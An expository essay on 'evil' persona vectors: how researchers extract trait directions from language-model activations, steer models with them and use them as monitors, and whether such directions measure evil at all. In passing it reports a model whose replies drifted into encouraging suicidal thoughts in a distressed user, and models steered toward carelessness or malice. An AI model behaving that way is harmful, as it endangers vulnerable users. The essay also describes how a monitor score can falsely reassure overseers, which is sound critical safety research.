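# Whose Concept of Evil a Contrastively Extracted Trait Direction Measures

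## How a trait direction is built and what could go into it

A trait direction is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that researchers compute from the inner workings of a language model and take to represent a character trait such as evil, politeness or humour. They have the model write some text that shows the trait and some that shows its opposite, record what the model computes in each case, and subtract one record from the other. Researchers can use the resulting vector to estimate how much of the trait is present while a model is running, or to push the model toward the trait or away from it. Both uses are attractive for AI safety, and a trustworthy measurement of "evil" from inside a model would be most useful when the model's text looks fine.

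The people who build a trait direction choose its label. Whether a direction labelled "evil" tracks evil, and if so whose idea of evil, depends on the texts used to compute it, and people wrote few of those texts.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. The numbers in this vector are the model's activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran some of their tests on GPT-2-XL, a small model with 1,600 activations per token. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) worked with 3,584 activations per token at layer 20 of the open model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct.

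Those numbers are not informative when read one at a time. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving the whole vector in that direction makes the text more formal, say, or more hostile. If each token had only two numbers, the direction could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. With 3,584 numbers the arithmetic is the same, but the direction can no longer be drawn.

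Projection measures how far an activation lies along the arrow. The score of an activation a on a direction v is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

where a · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used this formula to show people what sort of chatbot they were about to create. They took the user's system prompt, the standing instruction that configures a chatbot before a conversation starts, projected the activations of its last token onto directions for toxicity, empathy and six other traits, and displayed the scores as a chart. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, followed a projection turn by turn through a conversation between the model Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress. The score drifted away from the model's usual assistant character, and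 the replies ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream while the model writes, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added twice their "careless" direction, and the average carelessness of the answers rose from 2.8 to 96.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their "self-interested" direction raised the average self-interest score only from 7.7 to 20.8, which they attribute to the model's safety training.

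Researchers used the subtraction method on other concepts before applying it to personality. Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", then added the difference while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The model wrote a declaration of love. Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied a wider family of such methods to honesty, power-seeking and other safety topics. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides this kind of work into two steps, reading a concept from contrasting inputs and then controlling the model with it. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead of one to get a less noisy vector.

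In July 2025 Chen and colleagues automated the procedure. Their method turns a written description of a trait into a trait direction, and they called a direction built this way a persona vector. The method requires no training and needs less data than a probe, which is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property from activations. Lu and colleagues soon ran a version of it on 275 roles and 240 traits, and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, covered 53 traits in two open models.

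### The recipe

Re-implementations differ in their details but follow the same sequence. A researcher writes a short definition of the trait, which for evil amounts to harming and manipulating people out of malice. A capable language model then uses the definition to generate the other materials needed. For Feng and colleagues, these included five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other suppressing it. There were also forty questions likely to bring the trait out, half for building the direction and half for testing it, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100.

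In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) built directions for evil and six other traits to test how they affect the writing and marking of school answers. Under their sample instruction for evil, the model must show evil intentions and concentrate on causing suffering. The questions are more ordinary, and one used in more than one study is about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

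Next, the target model, the one under study, answers the questions under the opposed prompts. Five prompts and twenty questions make 100 combinations, the number that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used for each trait in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. This procedure requires a post-trained model, one trained further to act as an assistant and follow instructions. A base model has only learned to continue text, so to get directions from base models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to rewrite the system prompts as descriptions of a man named Alex and the questions as situations he might face.

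Many answers fail to do what the prompt asked because the model refuses, produces nonsense, or gives sensible advice despite the instruction. So another language model, the judge, scores every answer, and the researchers discard those on the wrong side of a threshold, typically 50 out of 100. Wu and Henriksson kept an answer only if it scored at least 50 for showing the intended trait and at least 50 for coherence. Karny and colleagues kept answers to the trait prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the opposite prompts that scored below 50. Geng and colleagues were stricter and discarded everything between 30 and 70. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the filter essential, especially for models so early in their training that much of their output is noise.

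The rest is arithmetic. For each surviving answer, the researchers average the activations over all the tokens of the answer at a chosen layer, which leaves one vector per answer. They average those vectors over the trait answers, do the same for the opposite answers, and subtract:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the vectors from answers that show the trait and h⁻ for the vectors from answers that show its opposite. The trait direction is the difference between their means. This step uses no human ratings of evil and no texts other than these two sets of answers.

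### Whose idea of evil goes in

The researcher supplies the definition of the trait and also, less visibly, its opposite. Wu and Henriksson set evil against good. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe their contrast as evil against harmless, but the sample prompt they print for the harmless side goes further and describes a man devoted to other people's wellbeing. These are different contrasts, and because v is a difference, changing the opposing texts changes the direction even if every evil text stays the same.

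Most of the actual words come from the prompt-writing model. Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Karny and colleagues Claude Haiku 3.5, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite prompts for base models. If the evil characters such a model tends to invent are gloating ones, the instructions will call for gloating, and no one need have decided that gloating is part of evil. (Feng and colleagues found that directions for ordinary personality traits steered nearly as well when a much smaller model wrote the prompts, which shows that the recipe is forgiving and says little about what the prompts put into it.)

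The target model writes the evil text itself, and its training limits what it will write. Zeng and colleagues could not build an evil direction for gpt-oss-20b in the standard way, because the model refused to produce examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. Geng and colleagues had a milder problem with Qwen, which gave fewer usable answers when the prompt simply named a negative trait. They solved it by asking the model to play a fictional character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning, but the resulting direction then also reflects how the novelist and the television studio portrayed him. Karny and colleagues suspected that refusals also reduce the number of examples for safety-relevant traits and make those directions less faithful. The trait average reflects evil as performed by a model trained not to be evil, and only in the cases where it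 complied.

A judge model then scores the responses, and the scores determine which ones are kept. Six studies, by Feng, Wu, Karny, Moskvoretskii, Geng and Lu and their respective colleagues, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, the model that would not write evil text on request. They first checked on three traits, including evil, that its scores rose and fell much as GPT-4.1-mini's did. Moskvoretskii and colleagues warn that their judge may systematically favor certain ways of expressing a trait, in which case the filter would keep one style of evil and remove another.

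The judge does about as well as a human annotator. Geng and colleagues showed annotators 100 answers, drawn from their work on hundreds of traits, without revealing which pole the prompt had asked for. The judge agreed with the annotators on 73% of the answers, while the annotators agreed with one another on 76%.

The judge can influence the choice of layer as well as the filtering. A common method is to steer at several layers and keep the one where the judge scores the trait highest. Feng and colleagues chose layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B because the average score there was 71.4, against 56.9 or less at the four other layers they tried. Karny and colleagues did not use the judge for this step. They had Claude Haiku write new system prompts expressing a trait at five levels of strength and kept the layer whose projections followed those levels best. But Claude Haiku had also written the prompts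 used to build the directions. In both designs, a model that helped make the direction also helped validate it, so the validation is rather weak evidence that the direction represents the trait it is named after.

### What subtraction keeps

Subtraction removes what the two sets of answers have in common and keeps every average difference between them. If the evil answers are also longer, ruder and more theatrical than the good ones, then v includes length, rudeness and theatricality as well as malice, each in proportion to the size of the difference. Tone, format and role-play framing are surface features, which means they accompany a trait but are not part of it.

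To illustrate the danger, suppose a model had only three activations per token, each with a clear meaning, which does not happen in real models. The first number measures malice, the second role-play, and the third hostile tone. The good answers average (0, 0, 0) and the evil answers average (2, 3, 2). The second number is large because an assistant has to play a character to be evil but not to be helpful. The direction is the difference between the two averages, v = (2, 3, 2), which has length √17, or about 4.12.

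We can now score two new texts. The first is a villain's monologue, recited by an actor who means no harm. Its activation is (0, 3, 2), so its projection is (0 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 4.12, or about 3.15. The second is a calm, courteous message from someone who does mean harm. Its activation is (2, 0, 0), so its projection is 4 / 4.12, or about 0.97. The harmless monologue scores more than three times as high on the "evil" direction as the courteous message.

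The remedy is to match the contrast set, the paired texts that the direction comes from, more closely. If the good answers are also in character, role-play cancels out, and if they are hostile in tone too, so does tone.

| Invented contrast set | v | Actor's recital | Quiet malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers plain and friendly | (2, 3, 2) | 3.15 | 0.97 |
| Good answers in character | (2, 0, 2) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
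| Good answers in character and hostile in tone | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

Steering would not expose the fault in the top row. Adding (2, 3, 2) to the activations raises malice, acting and hostility together, so a judge reading the output would see evil and give a high mark. All three vectors would pass this test, even though they are far from identical. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of agreement between two directions, is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Between the top and bottom rows it is only 0.49.

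A similar ambiguity shows up in practice. Wu and Henriksson found that models steered toward either evil or impoliteness marked student answers more harshly. Harsh marking is as consistent with a sour tone as with malice.

Averaging over hundreds of pairs, as Rimsky and colleagues introduced, reduces random noise but cannot remove a difference that recurs in every pair. Matching the two sides of each pair carefully does more to remove such differences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of the safety of models with assigned personalities, builds 200 sentence pairs for each of the Big Five, psychology's five broad dimensions of personality, and matches the two sentences in each pair for length, topic and syntax. A sample pair for formality in Venkatesh and Kurapath's *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) is matched far less closely. One side asks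 for a professional email on quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about the quarter, so medium and audience change along with formality. The persona-vector recipe falls somewhere between the two. Both sets of responses answer the same questions, which holds the topic roughly fixed, but almost everything else can vary with the trait.

### Validity

Psychologists met this difficulty with personality tests. An anxiety questionnaire yields a number, but nobody can observe the anxiety directly to check the number against it. An American Psychological Association committee that worked on testing standards from 1950 to 1954 introduced the term construct validity for this problem, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained what it involved. The paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected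 in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after.

The question of whose concept of evil a trait direction measures matters only if "evil" means more than the procedure used to extract the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues concede that nobody has defined "persona" precisely, and they use a written description and a scoring rubric instead. If "evil" meant only whatever scores high on that rubric, there would be little left to validate, but people who worry about an evil AI presumably mean something else.

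Cronbach and Meehl give a hypothetical example in which scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation alone doesn't show whether the test measures proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But if the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are and with an established anxiety scale, and barely correlate with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an implausible explanation.

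They were equally wary of the standard used to check a test. A psychiatrist may rate a patient as rigid because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, so agreement with the psychiatrist is weak support for a test. A judge model's score can be wrong in the same way. The projection and the judge are both fallible measures, and they may agree because both respond to the same villainous tone.

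Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into two requirements. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that a measure of one trait does not respond to different traits that resemble it. A test can fail on discriminant validity alone if it correlates too highly with measures of other traits. Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with subtests of the same form from a general test of mental alertness, so the test had not isolated social intelligence.

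Campbell and Fiske also argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait and the method used to measure it. For a trait direction, the method includes the system prompts, the chat format and the judge's threshold. Karny and colleagues observed an effect of method when shorter system prompts produced projections of larger magnitude than longer ones with equivalent content. Getting the same vector by rerunning the same recipe on the same model is therefore poor evidence of validity. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it shows reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, while validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

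### Four rival answers

What an "evil" direction measures is in dispute, and the candidate answers are these:

- It captures a concept of evil that people broadly share and that the model absorbed from their writing.
- It captures the model's stereotype of a villain, the cruel and theatrical figure of fiction, which overlaps with what people mean by evil and leaves out much of it.
- It captures the wording and framing of the prompts, so that a different set of instructions would have produced a different "evil".
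- It captures nothing unique, because many different directions can push a model toward evil behaviour about equally well, and the one a recipe happens to return is a useful tool with no single meaning.

The actor's recital is a discriminant test of these answers. On the shared-concept view, it should score low and quiet malice should score high, while a villain stereotype would reverse the order. Convergent tests are harder to interpret. If the direction mainly reflects the prompts, it should change when they change, and if many directions work equally well, two that disagree may both be adequate. Agreement across models is consistent with both the shared concept and the stereotype, since models trained on the same novels and films could have learned the same cliché.

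## What people mean by evil and which meaning the prompts carry

A trait direction can capture a shared concept of evil only if there is one. Philosophers disagree about whether evil requires malice, pleasure in doing wrong or enormous harm, and a few would give up the word. Psychologists add that many people's picture of evildoers fits few real ones. Researchers who build an "evil" direction take a position on most of these disputes through the instructions they use, usually without saying so.

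### Harm, motive and pleasure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013, revised 2022) separates a broad concept of evil from a narrow one. The broad concept covers anything bad, including toothaches and harmless lies. The narrow concept, the one that matters here, covers only the most despicable acts and characters.

The most inclusive accounts start from the harm to the victim. Claudia Card defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". A harm is intolerable, in her sense, if it makes victims feel that their lives are no longer worth living, as severe suffering or the loss of food, clean water or human contact can. Card left out the perpetrator's motives because she wanted the theory to focus on relieving suffering. On her account, people can do evil out of greed or fear.

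Critics reply that some evil acts do no harm. Police may stop a bomber in time, and someone who secretly enjoys watching a stranger's agony does not add to it. One answer is that these people have evil characters even though their acts are not evil. This matters for trait directions because they are supposed to represent character.

Other philosophers define evil by its motive. Some require malice, a wish to do wrong because it is wrong, or a wish to destroy others for its own sake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, theorists who restrict evil this way sometimes call their subject "pure", "diabolical" or "monstrous" evil, which suggests that they are describing one form of evil rather than evil in general.

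Eve Garrard instead defines evil by a failure to see the victim's interests as a reason. When a child is drowning in a shallow pond, a decent person gives no weight at all to keeping their clothes dry, whereas Garrard's evildoer gives no weight at all to the child's life. Critics find this too strict, since a man who feels a faint urge to help but lets the child drown to stay dry would not count as evil. Matthew Kramer's account lists three motives (sadism, heartlessness and recklessness), while Paul Formosa adds anger and fear and doubts that any list could be complete. Todd Calder gives no list of motives, and says instead that an evildoer wants the victim's serious harm, or something that cannot come about without it, for the sake of a goal that isn't worth the harm.

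Hillel Steiner gives the simplest account, in which evil acts are wrong acts that the people doing them enjoy. But a serial killer who tortures people without enjoying it still seems to do evil, while someone who enjoys telling a white lie does not. Colin McGinn similarly proposes that people of evil character take pleasure in others' pain and are pained by others' pleasure. Calder's counterexample is a driver who routinely runs down pedestrians out of indifference and feels nothing.

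### Evil without malice, and the case for dropping the word

Hannah Arendt gave the best-known description of evil without malice. In 1961 she reported for *The New Yorker* on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi camps. She found no monstrous motives in him, attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness" and called him "terrifyingly normal". Other writers dispute her suggestion that ordinary people can be regular sources of evil. But even if Arendt misjudged Eichmann, an official of the kind she described would do evil by Card's definition but not by Steiner's.

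The psychologist Stanley Milgram showed that many ordinary people would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks if a researcher told them to. Luke Russell counts people as evil only if they are strongly disposed to evil acts when nobody is deceiving, threatening or pressing them, so he does not conclude that most people are evil. The method for extracting a trait direction does not meet this condition, because a system prompt instructs the model to write evil text. The direction might represent what evil looks like in text, but on Russell's account that text is poor evidence about the model's character.

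Sceptics think we should abandon the concept of evil. Philip Cole discusses the two ten-year-old boys who tortured and murdered two-year-old James Bulger. He thinks people call such children evil when they can't explain what the children did, and that the word doesn't explain it either. Friedrich Nietzsche argued that the powerless invented the concept out of resentment, as revenge on their oppressors. Card replies that people can abuse any moral term, including "wrong". Garrard replies that "evil" does explain something if evil acts come from a distinctive kind of motive. If the sceptics are right, though, an accurate "evil" direction could measure only how people portray those they condemn.

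### Four roots and a myth

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister approaches evil through the people who commit it, and writes in *Human Evil* (2020) that most of them do not regard their actions as evil. His 2004 chapter with Vohs, *Four Roots of Evil*, sorts their reasons into four kinds. Moskvoretskii and colleagues later used these four kinds to classify text written by models.

- **Instrumental evil** is harm as a means to something else. A robber hurts people to get their money and will usually stop if they hand it over.
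- **Threatened egotism** is violence against someone who challenges a flattering self-image, as when a man beats an acquaintance for mocking him in public.
- **Idealism** is harm in the service of a supposed good. Baumeister's examples include the Crusades and the mass killings under Nazi and communist rule. He accepts that some crusaders were after money or adventure, but thinks many sincerely believed they were doing God's work.
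- **Sadism** is harm for pleasure. A victim has little to offer a torturer whose reward is the suffering itself.

These are not equally common. In *The Dark Side of High Self-Esteem*, Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996) reviewed research on aggression and crime and concluded that violence most often results from threatened egotism. They thought only a minority of it could be understood as a rational way to get or protect material rewards.

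The popular picture of evil is different. In *Evil*, Baumeister calls it the "myth of pure evil", and Webster and Saucier (2013), in *Angels and Demons Are Among Us*, break it into eight beliefs. Evildoers harm people intentionally, and mainly because they enjoy it. Their victims are innocent and good. Evildoers come from outside the community and threaten its peace and order. They were born evil or became permanently evil, they are egotistical, and they cannot control their rage. Of the four roots, sadism dominates this picture and egotism plays a part, but the picture leaves out the opportunist and the sincere idealist.

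People differ in how strongly they believe in pure evil. Webster and Saucier wrote 65 statements about it, had psychology students rate them from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 7 (agree very strongly), and kept the 22 that went together best. The scores were close to normally distributed, so belief in pure evil seems to be a matter of degree. Higher scorers were more likely to support the death penalty and pre-emptive military attacks, and to oppose rehabilitating criminals. Webster and Saucier dropped statements about innocent victims and about evildoers as outsiders because they did not fit well enough with the rest, so there is no single agreed version of the myth of pure evil.

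A large military base near the university may have influenced the students' attitudes, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. That could have shifted the average, but it would not explain the disagreement within the sample. In *Demons are everywhere* (2015), Webster and Saucier reported that some people see a criminal as a demon whether or not he shows the stereotypical signs of evil. Two people describing the same killer may therefore have different ideas of what makes him evil. A language model presumably learned from both kinds of description, and the prompts help determine which kind the direction reflects.

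### The definition in the prompts

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) print the full materials for an evil direction in *Steering at the Source*, using prompts from the repository that Chen and colleagues released with the original method. In these materials, evil means actively trying to harm, manipulate and hurt human beings "out of malice and hatred". It involves deliberately working against human flourishing, using deceit and cruelty, and putting people's destruction or torment "above all other goals". Evil entities also "derive satisfaction from human pain" and oppose humanity maliciously "in all their actions".

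The requirement of malice comes from the motive accounts, and the satisfaction in pain comes from Steiner and McGinn. The words "in all their actions" add a more contentious claim, a version of Daniel Haybron's view that evil people are vicious almost all the time. The usual objection to Haybron is that most people would call a man evil if he regularly tortured children for fun, even if he was also genuinely kind to the elderly.

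The definition leaves out how much harm is done, which is central to Card's account. A spiteful schoolyard bully comes closer to meeting the definition than an official who calmly sends thousands of people to their deaths. The definition also overlaps considerably with the myth of pure evil. Both include intentional harm, enjoyment and unchanging wickedness, and "entities" that oppose "humanity" sound much like the myth's outsiders.

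| Wrongdoer | Card's harm account | Steiner's pleasure account | Definition in the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturer who hates his victims and enjoys their pain | Evil | Evil | Evil |
| Robber who maims people for money | Evil | Only if he enjoys it | Not evil |
| Indifferent official who arranges deportations | Evil | Not evil | Not evil |
| Zealot who kills for a better world | Evil | Only if he enjoys it | Not evil, unless hatred is his real motive |
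| Negligent manager whose factory poisons a town | Arguable | Not evil | Not evil |

The zealot fits the definition poorly because it requires him to work against human flourishing, and he thinks he is promoting it. Baumeister considers idealists harder to compromise with than opportunists because they often believe their cause requires the victim's death. By that standard, the definition omits some of the most dangerous people.

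Leaving out negligent people is easier to defend, because philosophers generally require an evildoer to intend or foresee the suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Card as requiring actual foresight, although her phrase "reasonably foreseeable" might seem to cover people who merely should have known. A manager who avoids reading safety reports because he suspects what is in them is a harder case. Several philosophers think this kind of self-deception plays a significant part in evil, and a definition based on deliberate malice leaves it out too.

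The definition reaches the model through five pairs of system prompts. Each evil prompt begins by stating that the model is an evil assistant and then uses part of the definition, such as taking satisfaction in human suffering or showing hatred toward humanity. Izawa and colleagues call the opposing prompts "neutral", but these call for kindness, honesty, compassion and care for humanity, so the contrast is between a sadist and something like a saint. Some philosophers think that an evil person is the mirror image of a moral saint. Russell disagrees because some clear examples of evil people have admirable traits, such as courage and loyalty, that help them reach their immoral goals.

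Neither side of this contrast covers indifference. The official neither hates people nor cares for them, so the prompts do not determine where a text in his voice would fall along the direction. It might get a middling score simply because it lacks warmth, and a reader could not tell from that score whether the text was mildly malicious or only cold.

The judge model's rubric repeats the malice, the hatred and the satisfaction in pain, so the filter selects for the same idea of evil. Izawa and colleagues checked the judge against three human annotators, using ten pairs of answers for each trait. In each pair the judge had scored one answer above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, and the annotators picked the one that showed more of the trait. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time on evil, the lowest figure among six traits, against 92.8% overall, but with only ten pairs per trait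 the gap means little. The test was also easy, because the annotators only had to tell a strong case from a weak one, and it cannot show whether they would have counted the official or the zealot as evil.

### Whether a stated definition is enough

A researcher could defend the narrow definition on the grounds that malice is a central case of evil, scientists often define words more narrowly than ordinary speakers do, and readers can look the definition up. A contrast set that mixed torturers, officials and zealots might also average together things with little in common. Card's account would be hard to turn into a rubric because it depends on how badly a victim's life goes, and the answer a judge model scores often doesn't include that information. Anyone worried about indifference could build a separate direction for it.

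This is a good defence of measuring malice but a weaker one of calling the result "evil", because the restriction has to be stated wherever the label is used, and papers tend to omit it. Izawa and colleagues describe the trait in their main text as "malicious behavior" and mention the hatred and the pleasure only in an appendix. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use several definitions in one paper. Their introduction describes a character who harms or manipulates people by deceit and cruelty, with no motive given, which would cover the robber and many zealots. An appendix adds malice. Their prompts for generating evil stories contain the whole definition, including hatred and satisfaction in pain, which excludes most of those people.

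The texts used to extract the direction may not fit the stated definition either. The evil prompts contain the word "evil", so anything the model associates with that word can enter the answers, even if the definition leaves it out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give a sample evil response to the question about a neighbour's lost wallet, which is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty because the neighbour should have been more careful. This is selfish and contemptuous, but it shows no hatred of humanity or pleasure in pain. It is instrumental evil, which was also the most common kind in the text their steered models produced. If answers like this pass the filter, the direction covers more than the published definition does, and a reader who relies on the definition will misunderstand what the direction measures.

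The mismatch matters most when a score is low. If the direction works as defined, a high score is some evidence of malice, but a low score gives no information about harm done from indifference or conviction. Someone monitoring a score labeled "evil" would still naturally find a low one reassuring. An AI system that hurt people because their welfare had no bearing on its task would be more like Calder's driver than like a torturer. Renaming the direction "sadistic malice" would make the narrow definition much easier to defend and make clear that cases like the driver's need a different test.

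## The view that the direction captures a concept people share

The case for a shared concept starts with training, which rewards a language model for predicting the next word. Much human writing is about what people are like. If a landlord in a story evicts a sick tenant and laughs about it, "heartless" is a likely word for him and "gentle" an unlikely one. To predict such text well, a model must learn which traits writers put together and which they treat as opposites. A direction computed from its activations should then reflect those relations. The direction would capture an idea of evil that many writers share, and the researcher's prompts would only have located it.

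Psychologists have long relied on a similar argument, the lexical hypothesis, which holds that people develop words for the important differences between them. *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality* (Saucier, 2007) describes these distinctions as embedded within languages. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed nearly 18,000 English terms for describing people. The Big Five personality traits came from later studies in which volunteers rated themselves or their acquaintances on a few hundred such words, and researchers looked for groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together.

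In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) used language models instead of volunteers to measure the similarities among 435 adjectives, then compared the results with survey ratings of the same words. The three largest factors matched their survey counterparts with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Two of the Big Five, neuroticism and openness, appeared only weakly. Cutler and Condon accept that a language model reflects the meanings of words rather than judgments of behaviour, because under the lexical hypothesis the two have the same structure. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) recovered factors corresponding to all of the Big Five from the probabilities that a model gave to trait adjectives.

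Those results are about trait words, but a trait direction comes from activations recorded while a model acts out a trait, and the same structure might not appear there. Geng and colleagues tested whether it does, using far more traits than studies that build one direction at a time.

### Two maps of the same traits

Geng and colleagues took their human data from an online quiz run by the Open Source Psychometrics Project. Volunteers say which films, series and books they know, then place characters from them on sliders between two opposite descriptions, such as cowardly and brave. The release they used has 77.4 million ratings from 3.4 million anonymous raters. The researchers removed scales about demographics, looks or occupation, and scales on which too few characters came near either end. This left 414 scales and 2,000 characters, with a median of 26 ratings for each character on each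 scale.

Geng and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales across the 2,000 characters. If people rate the same characters as cruel and vengeful, those two traits are close together on the resulting map. The map is very stable. When the researchers split the raters into random halves and built a map from each, the two maps correlated at 0.998.

The model's map comes from a variant of the persona-vector recipe. For each scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten everyday scenarios in which people at opposite ends would behave differently. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct then responded to each scenario as five characters from one end and five from the other, three times per character, for 150 responses per end. The judge filter left enough usable responses for 385 scales. Geng and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each of these scales, then correlated every pair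 of directions across their 3,584 components.

They compared the maps with a Mantel test, a method from biostatistics for comparing two tables of relations. With 385 scales there are 385 × 384 / 2 = 73,920 pairs, and each pair has one number on the human map, H, and one on the model's map, L. The test statistic is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of numbers:

r = correlation of H(i, j) with L(i, j), over all pairs of scales i < j

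Each scale takes part in 384 of the 73,920 numbers, so the numbers are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would wrongly treat them as if they were. The Mantel test instead shuffles the scale labels on one map many times and records how well the maps match by chance. The shuffled maps gave correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, while the unshuffled maps had a correlation of 0.765. A straight-line relationship with one map therefore accounts for about 59% of the variation in the other (0.765 squared).

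Some of this agreement comes from near-synonyms such as "friendly" and "warm", which are easy for a model to match. To exclude such pairs, Geng and colleagues linked any two scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more, positively or negatively, and dropped every pair of scales connected by a chain of these links. The correlation on the remaining 58,623 pairs was 0.708.

They also looked for the main axes along which the 385 directions differ. The first, intellectual competence, accounts for 37% of the variance and includes scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and vague–precise. The second, social warmth, accounts for 22% and includes warm–cold, forgiving–vengeful, cruel–kind and grumpy–cheery. Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same two axes in 1968, when they asked people to judge trait words.

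Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is latent in language. A system that learned about people only from text has recovered the organisation that people use, so any capable learner could presumably do the same. This is a good argument for the shared-concept view. People supplied all the ratings in the human map, although GPT-4.1-mini identified the scales about demographics, looks and occupation for removal. The methods that agree here therefore differ much more than a projection and a judge model's score do.

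### How the traits nearest to evil fared

A strong average could hide a poor result for the one trait of interest, so Geng and colleagues also scored each scale separately. They correlated each scale's relations to the other 384 scales on the human map with the same relations on the model's map. The median correlation was 0.80.

Empath–psychopath ranked first of the 385 scales, at 0.923. Debased–pure was tenth at 0.913, and deranged–reasonable was fourteenth at 0.907. Scales on which people have little to agree about, such as Coke–Pepsi (0.096) and activist–nonpartisan (−0.142), were near the bottom. If the model's representation of bad character were garbled, empath–psychopath should not have ranked first.

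The scale closest to the malice in the standard "evil" prompts is probably cruel–kind, but the paper doesn't print its score. It lists only the top and bottom fifteen scales, so the score for cruel–kind must lie between 0.300 and 0.907, a range too wide to be of much use. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) used a 464-scale version of the quiz data whose descriptions include "demonic", "genocidal" and "traitorous", but none of these appears in the printed results either.

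The other scales that scored near the top with empath–psychopath are also a reason for caution. Mad–glad scored 0.922, bitter–sweet 0.920 and positive–negative 0.918. These scales have little to do with morality, but each has an obviously nicer end. A scale could score well here mainly because people and the model agree on which end is nicer, and that agreement would not distinguish a murderer from someone who is merely bad-tempered. Empath–psychopath, the best-matched scale, also doesn't quite fit the "evil" prompts. They describe a sadist, while a psychopath, in the sense of someone without empathy, is closer to the indifference that the prompts leave out.

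### Characters the model had not played

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the directions work on a different kind of text. They collected the lines that Wikiquote attributes to 256 characters, with at least 300 words for each, and excluded characters the model had played when they built the directions. They ran each character's lines through Qwen, averaged the activations, and correlated the average with every direction. This gave each character a profile of 385 scores to compare with the human ratings. The quoted lines contain almost no trait words, so the method could not succeed by detecting words like "cruel".

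The median correlation between the two profiles was 0.328 over all 385 scales. Over the 195 scales that had scored above 0.8 in the earlier comparison, the median was 0.403, and 93% of characters had a positive correlation. Michael Corleone of *The Godfather* had a correlation of 0.77. This is an achievement for directions built from role-played answers to everyday scenarios, but a correlation of 0.4 is far too low for anyone to rely on a single character's score.

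The test against chance was lenient. Geng and colleagues shuffled the trait labels and found that shuffled profiles never did as well as the real ones. But a method that gave every character the profile of a fairly clever and fairly brave protagonist, without distinguishing between them, would also beat shuffled labels, because many fictional characters are fairly clever and fairly brave. Shuffling the characters instead, so that Michael Corleone's lines are compared with Aladdin's ratings, would rule this out. The individual cases that Geng and colleagues plot are evidence against it, since they include heroes and villains with correlations from 0.50 to 0.73 and one profile could hardly fit both, but these cases were chosen as illustrations.

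The failures are more informative than the average. Little John, Robin Hood's loyal companion, came out at −0.51 because his blunt lines score as cold and self-interested. Aladdin (−0.26) talks cleverly and scores as studious, but people see him as a spontaneous goof-off. The lawyer Denny Crane of *Boston Legal* speaks with great confidence, which hides his absent-mindedness and decline. Geng and colleagues say all the negative results arise because the projections follow how a character talks, even when his speech doesn't match his personality.

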